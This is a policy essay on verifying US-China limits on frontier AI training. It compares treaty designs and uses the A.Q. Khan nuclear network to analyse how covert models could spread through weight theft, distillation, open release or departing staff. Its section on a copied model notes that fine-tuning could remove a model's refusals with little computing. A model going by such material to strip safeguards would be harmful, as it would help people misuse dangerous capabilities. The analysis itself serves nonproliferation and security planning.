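Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, stays closest to the NPT in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. He notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for export-controlled nuclear goods, so suppliers should find the rule easier to enforce. The United States and its allies would also build frontier models in a joint project, whose last phase would be agreements with adversaries.

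The draft by Scher and colleagues instead makes the two adversaries, the United States and China, the initial members of an Executive Council, which could later add other states with power over AI development. A technical body would coordinate verification, but the draft also protects the two countries' own efforts to check on each other. Other governments would join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions and visa bans. The coalition could even disrupt a project outside the agreement.

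In a related two-tier design, the leading AI powers would inspect each other on equal terms, as under the INF Treaty, while an international agency inspected everyone else. The table compares these designs with the threat of sabotage.

| Design | How the United States and China would check each other | What would bind other countries | What would happen if one of the two cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
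| Chip agreement (Belfield) | Through an international agency, with agreements between adversaries coming late | No advanced chips without certified regulation | It could lose imported chips, which matters less to a country that makes its own |
| Coalition (Scher and colleagues) | Through a joint technical body and their own intelligence | Benefits, export controls, sanctions and possible disruption | The other could not outvote it in a council of two, and would have to respond itself |
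| Threatened sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Through their own intelligence | Controls on chips and protection of model weights | The other would try to disable the training run |
| Two tiers | Through mutual inspections | Inspections by an international agency | The other would leave the agreement and resume training |

Belfield's agreement is the most convincing of these for countries that have to import their chips, because it offers them roughly what the NPT offered, a valuable technology in return for inspections. It is the least convincing for China. The coalition draft deals with China directly, but Scher and colleagues say the political will for it doesn't exist. In a council of two, enforcement against one member also depends on what the other is prepared to do alone.

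The two-tier design fits the historical record best, because rivals have inspected each other and weaker states have accepted international inspectors. But it should not copy the NPT's distribution of effort, in which IAEA inspectors do most of their work in countries without nuclear weapons. A forbidden AI training run could finish fastest where the largest stocks of chips are, in hours rather than the months a small hidden cluster would need. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone, but that the next country would need a couple of years if both paused. The United States and China would therefore need the fastest checks, while slower ones could be enough for smaller AI powers.

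Other countries would still have reasons to object. Daley points out that any real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. They would be accepting inspections from an agency with no power over the two largest developers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would prefer one new organisation for all countries, modelled on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would continuously monitor signs such as electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

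They also expect trouble recruiting inspectors. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The United States and China could pay their own inspectors more, which is another argument for having the two countries inspect each other.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China are far from adopting any of these designs. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue (Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance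 of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026)). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides also discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

That month's summit in Washington produced the agreement on an incident channel and a continuing dialogue. China's foreign ministry described the dialogue as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Neither description mentions limits on training.

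Shortly before the summit, two participants in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 published proposals that go somewhat further. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. They concern what AI systems may do, so counting chips would not verify compliance.

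A hotline could still help with verification by letting one government ask about a suspicious training run before assuming the worst, but only if the other government answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, recalls that Chinese officials did not take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says that Chinese officials wait for the top leadership to agree on a response, which may take days or longer. A breakout using a large stock of declared chips could be over in less than a day.

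Each government would also need to know what its own companies are doing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. An agreement on training would need similar domestic reporting, so the requirements set up for even a modest incident channel could be useful later.

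American experts disagree about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, would like the talks to lead to some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, this would turn a dialogue about reducing risk into something like an arms control negotiation. But McGuire told a panel that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

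No written statement from Trump and Xi's 19 November meeting in Shenzhen included their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The public learned of it from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

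Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* reports informal talks about visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, an idea the Chinese side raised earlier in 2026. Such visits would not require either country to reveal the size of its arsenal. Beijing still resists arms control on the same terms as Washington and Moscow, because it has about 620 warheads and the United States has about 5,000. China is much closer to the United States in AI than in warheads, so it might accept equal terms more easily for training runs than for nuclear weapons.

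## How a finished model could spread: the A.Q. Khan comparison

An agreement between the United States and China would limit who trains frontier models, but a finished model can reach people who never trained one. Nuclear technology spread this way from the 1970s until 2003, through a network that the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan built on stolen centrifuge designs. The comparison matters for the choice of benchmark because a covert model that spread beyond its builder could do more harm than the builder gained by making it.

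### How the centrifuges spread

After finishing his doctorate in 1972, Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) describes how few obstacles he faced. His security clearance did not cover Urenco's plant at Almelo, but his employers let him visit it. They also asked him to translate secret centrifuge documents, including the most advanced German design, and left him unsupervised with them for 16 days. India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. He went to Pakistan at the end of 1975, probably taking designs, assembly instructions and a list of about 100 suppliers.

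Pakistan needed the list because it could not make most of the parts itself. Two Dutch companies sold it 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge. The Dutch government asked them not to, but had no export ban to stop them. Even with the designs and the parts, Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta kept breaking down. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) dates the plant's first highly enriched uranium to 1985 or 1986, ten years after Khan returned to Pakistan.

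In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed because he was starting to sell them. Western intelligence agencies reportedly could not explain the extra orders.

| Customer | What it received | Where it stood in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Centrifuges from 1987, then parts for 500 more and drawings of a better model in the mid-1990s | Finishing a linked set of 164 centrifuges |
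| Libya | From 1997, 20 assembled centrifuges, parts for 200 more, uranium gas and a bomb design | Gave up its programme with part of an order for 10,000 advanced centrifuges undelivered |
| North Korea | Probably from the late 1990s, centrifuges, drawings and uranium gas | Denied having an enrichment programme, though the CIA believed it was building a plant |

The first two rows are based largely on what Iran and Libya told the IAEA. The third is less certain because it is based on Khan's reported confession and the accounts of American officials.

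The Libyan order shows how much hardware a bomb programme needs. A plant with 10,000 centrifuges requires about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*. Khan's associates hired workshops in several countries to make different parts, and most of the workers probably did not know what they were for. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and intermediaries in Dubai repackaged them and forwarded them under false papers. After the network was exposed, South African officials found a system for running 1,000 centrifuges that was also meant for Libya (Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*). By 2006 the IAEA had counted 30 companies in 30 countries involved in the network.

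The bomb design was far easier to copy. It appeared to be a Chinese design from the 1960s with some important details missing, and much of the information Libya received fitted on one disc. Braun and Chyba cite an analyst who called the Libyan plans "copies of copies of copies", and conclude that other copies could be in circulation even if every known customer gave up its programme.

Routine safeguards did not expose Khan's network. Pakistan never joined the NPT or let inspectors into its centrifuge plants, and a workshop that makes centrifuge parts has no nuclear material for the IAEA to count. Dutch intelligence began watching Khan in the early 1970s, but American officials, who wanted to learn more about his activities, persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. Decades later the CIA penetrated the Malaysian company supplying the network, which led to the seizure of the ship *BBC China*,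 according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. Authorities removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya from the ship at Taranto, Italy, in October 2003. Libya renounced its nuclear programme that December and told investigators what it had bought.

IAEA inspectors did help to trace the suppliers. In 2003 they found highly enriched uranium in Iran. To show that it had not made the uranium itself, Iran named Pakistan as the source of its second-hand centrifuges. Intelligence officers had heard hints about Khan for years, but Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, confronted him only after the seizure (PBS Frontline World). Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him within a day but kept him under house arrest. Khan said that no official had authorised the sales, but Breivik and Toft find it implausible that nobody powerful knew.

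### Secondary proliferation and the response to it

Secondary proliferation is the spread of weapons technology from a state or network that recently or illicitly acquired it. Braun and Chyba call it "second-tier" proliferation, and they call groups of states that trade such technology among themselves proliferation rings. North Korea bought Soviet-made Scud missiles from Egypt in the late 1970s, took them apart and learned to build its own. It later supplied Pakistan with a longer-range missile, apparently in exchange for centrifuge technology, though Musharraf insisted that Pakistan had paid money.

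Each trade saves the buyer some of the work. Braun and Chyba infer from a CIA estimate that North Korea was on course to develop enrichment in about half the time that other developing countries had needed. Trading also weakens export controls, because new buyers need the original suppliers less as more countries become able to make centrifuge parts.

One of governments' two main responses was the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003. Eleven countries agreed to stop shipments of missiles and materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons passing through their territory. Liberia and Panama, where many foreign-owned ships are registered, agreed to let the United States board ships flying their flags. If either country doesn't answer a boarding request within two hours, the United States may treat that as consent. American officials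 count the search of the BBC China as the initiative's best-known success, but the searchers missed a crate of parts, which the Libyans reported after it reached them.

The second response was Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed in April 2004. It requires every state to ban non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to secure the materials for them and to control exports. The Council's permanent members agreed on a draft, and the Council then imposed the duties on all states without waiting years for a treaty. The resolution does not specify which countries exporters should refuse to supply, and a weak government cannot enforce it in territory it does not control.

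Braun and Chyba support both measures but think blocking supply will not be enough in the long run. Intercepting equipment at sea does not stop companies in more and more countries from learning to make it. Governments therefore also have to reduce demand for bombs, for example by offering security guarantees or help with energy.

For AI, the first response would be useful against smuggled chips but almost useless against model weights, which can be sent electronically. The second is a better precedent. The United States and China could agree on minimum security for powerful models and have the Security Council require it of every country. Neither would have to fear the other's veto, since both would be worse off if a third party obtained such a model. Enforcement might still be weak. By 2007, eight countries had charged about fifteen people over the Khan network, but the longest sentence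 was a little over seven years.

### Four routes for a model

**Theft** of a model's weights is the closest parallel to what Khan did at Almelo. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy them, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains. Sending one terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If a data centre limited all its outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same transfer would take three months, but an employee could still carry the weights out on a disk drive.

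Researchers at RAND have defined five levels of security for model weights. The first protects against amateur hackers, while the fifth would have to withstand intelligence organisations with more than 1,000 staff, which could spend several years recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached even the third level, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Companies may have improved since then.

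In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. This resembles North Korea's work on the Scuds, since the copier starts from a product it can obtain, legally or illegally. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek had built R1 by distilling OpenAI's o1. A competitor's allegation is weak evidence about R1, but distillation works in general. AI Frontiers describes it as a partial reconstruction of the weights, which is misleading because the new model has different weights and only behaves similarly.

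Distillation requires many outputs from the original model. A company that sells access to its model provides them to every customer, whereas a state could keep a covert model where no outsider can query it. Distillation is therefore a bigger threat to public models than to covert ones.

Some developers publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, so anyone can download the finished model. Nuclear technology has no real counterpart to this. North Korea probably based its plutonium reactors on a British design from the 1950s, using published technical literature, and Khan's laboratory published papers on building centrifuges, but readers of those publications still had to build the equipment themselves.

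*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes deterring rivals with sabotage, says open release may be worse than theft by a rival superpower. Nobody can withdraw a published model, and terrorists are more likely than governments to use it to make a biological weapon. The paper proposes that states agree never to release a model with the skills of an expert virologist. This would need reliable tests before release, but a model can later turn out to have abilities that its testers missed.

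**Staff who move.** Khan's knowledge and friendships were as useful to him as the documents. Henk Slebos, whom he had met at university in Delft, ran companies that sent technical goods to Pakistan about once a week in the 1990s. AI researchers who change employers bring their knowledge of methods, which can reduce the computation needed for the next model even if they take no weights. Hendrycks and colleagues add that officials might press a researcher to reveal secrets during a visit home.

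Strict vetting would also do damage. By some measures, almost half of the top AI researchers come originally from China, and Hendrycks and colleagues think removing Chinese nationals from American companies would drive away talent those companies need. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND research, points out that most staff do not need to read the full weights of the best models. A company could therefore apply the strictest rules to the few who do, but it would still have trouble keeping its methods secret.

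Of these routes, theft, departing staff and deliberate transfer to an ally seem the most likely to spread a covert model. Khan underestimated the risk that a recipient would reveal his dealings. Libya's disclosures exposed people across his network, and any government that received a covert model could also reveal it. Buyers also have reason to be suspicious. According to documents found in Iraq, Khan's network offered the country a bomb design in 1990, and the Iraqis declined because they feared an American trap. Pakistan and Iraq both deny that the documents are genuine. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest exploiting the same fear by announcing, truthfully or not, that stolen weights contain hidden weaknesses.

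### What the new owner could do with a copy

Iran was still finishing a small set of centrifuges 16 years after its first purchase, and Libya abandoned its programme after six years of deliveries. Both needed uranium, thousands of precise machines and people who could keep them running. Breivik and Toft concluded that no state could control the information, but that getting enough hardware undetected remained slow and expensive. This delay gave other governments time to intervene.

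A copied model involves no such delay, since it works as soon as its new owner loads it onto chips. One terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of 13 H100s. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave up to 16 unmonitored, so a thief could run a stolen model of this size on permitted hardware.

The thief could also adapt the model with further training. This usually takes about 1% of the main run's computation, so 1,000 H100s could do it in about a month for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Removing a model's refusals of dangerous requests might take far less computation.

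Chips become a constraint again when the owner wants to use the model on a larger scale. A group planning one cyberattack may need only a few copies of the model, but a government that wants AI systems to do the work of thousands of researchers needs a great many chips. Training a successor takes even more computing. A successor no larger than the original would occupy the same 1,000 H100s for nine years. A stolen model is therefore most dangerous when its owner can do great harm with little computing, and it helps a small state much less in catching up with the United States or China.

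This is why Hendrycks and colleagues include chips alongside weights in their plan for nonproliferation. They want sellers to obtain a licence for each high-end chip and report every resale. Updated software on the chips could use signal delays to estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and disable any that had crossed a forbidden border. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some chips would still get through. The controls are meant to limit terrorists and small hostile states, which is easier than finding every chip a superpower has hidden.

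### Why early detection matters more

The harm from a leak falls mostly on third parties, so the risk of one doesn't make cheating more attractive or raise the chance of detection needed to deter it, unless the builder expects to profit from spreading the model. It might, since Khan's network reportedly earned about $100 million from Libya, and a state could trade a model for oil or weapons. But even if the builder gains nothing from a leak, other countries have much more to lose when inspectors discover a training run late.

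Suppose a finished covert model has a fixed chance of leaking each month. The table uses invented chances of 5% for poor security and 1% for good security.

| Time since the model was finished | Chance of a leak with poor security | Chance of a leak with good security |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14% | 3% |
| 6 months | 26% | 6% |
| 12 months | 46% | 11% |
| 24 months | 71% | 21% |

Discovering the training run before it ends prevents these losses, except any from a leak of the partly trained weights. If inspectors find out a year later, the losses may continue even after that, because inspectors could not confirm that the violator had deleted every copy of the model.

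If a finished model could spread, limiting a violator's lead to a set number of months would not be enough. Rivals with enough chips to catch up quickly could meet that goal even if they discovered a run late, but catching up would not recover a leaked copy, and it would create another dangerous model that someone could steal. Parties that worry mainly about spread should therefore aim to find covert runs before they finish, even if they could catch up quickly.

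How much a leak matters depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so the lag for open models may be close to the six months that Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to need to catch up. If a covert model were three months ahead of the best known one and open models were six months behind, a public leak would give everyone its abilities about nine months early. That could be long enough for someone to do serious damage before defenders had prepared. If open models were only a month or two behind, the leak would matter much less, and so would the secrecy of the original run.

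### Protecting the weights

Inspecting training cannot recover a copied model, so an agreement would also need rules for securing weights. In the table, a year of good security carries about the same risk of a leak as two or three months of poor security. Inspectors could check security at declared sites but not for a covert model, whose security would depend entirely on the state that broke the agreement.

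Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that companies could keep their weights from a determined superpower without years of extreme effort. They would settle for security that stops well-resourced terrorists and disloyal insiders. That seems a sensible minimum for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, since both could already train comparable models and both want to keep them from everyone else. That level of security would not be enough if the covert model were far ahead of the other side's models, because a rival's spies would have the strongest reason to steal it.

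Verification could create leaks. American officials investigating the Khan network were reluctant to share classified information with the IAEA because they believed some of its members might use the agency to obtain nuclear secrets. Spies could similarly use data-centre inspections, or devices that intercept traffic between chips, to steal a model's weights. An agreement would have to let inspectors measure how much computing a site does without giving them access to the weights.

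Governments would also have to act on what they learned. The agencies watching Khan had reasons to wait, because an arrest would have deprived them of a source and a view of his contacts. Breivik and Toft think the agencies' main mistake was failing to see that he had moved from buying to selling. An agency that discovered a covert training run through a spy would face the same temptation to keep watching, but the run could finish within weeks. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance how soon a government must raise its suspicions, and how it could do so without naming its source.
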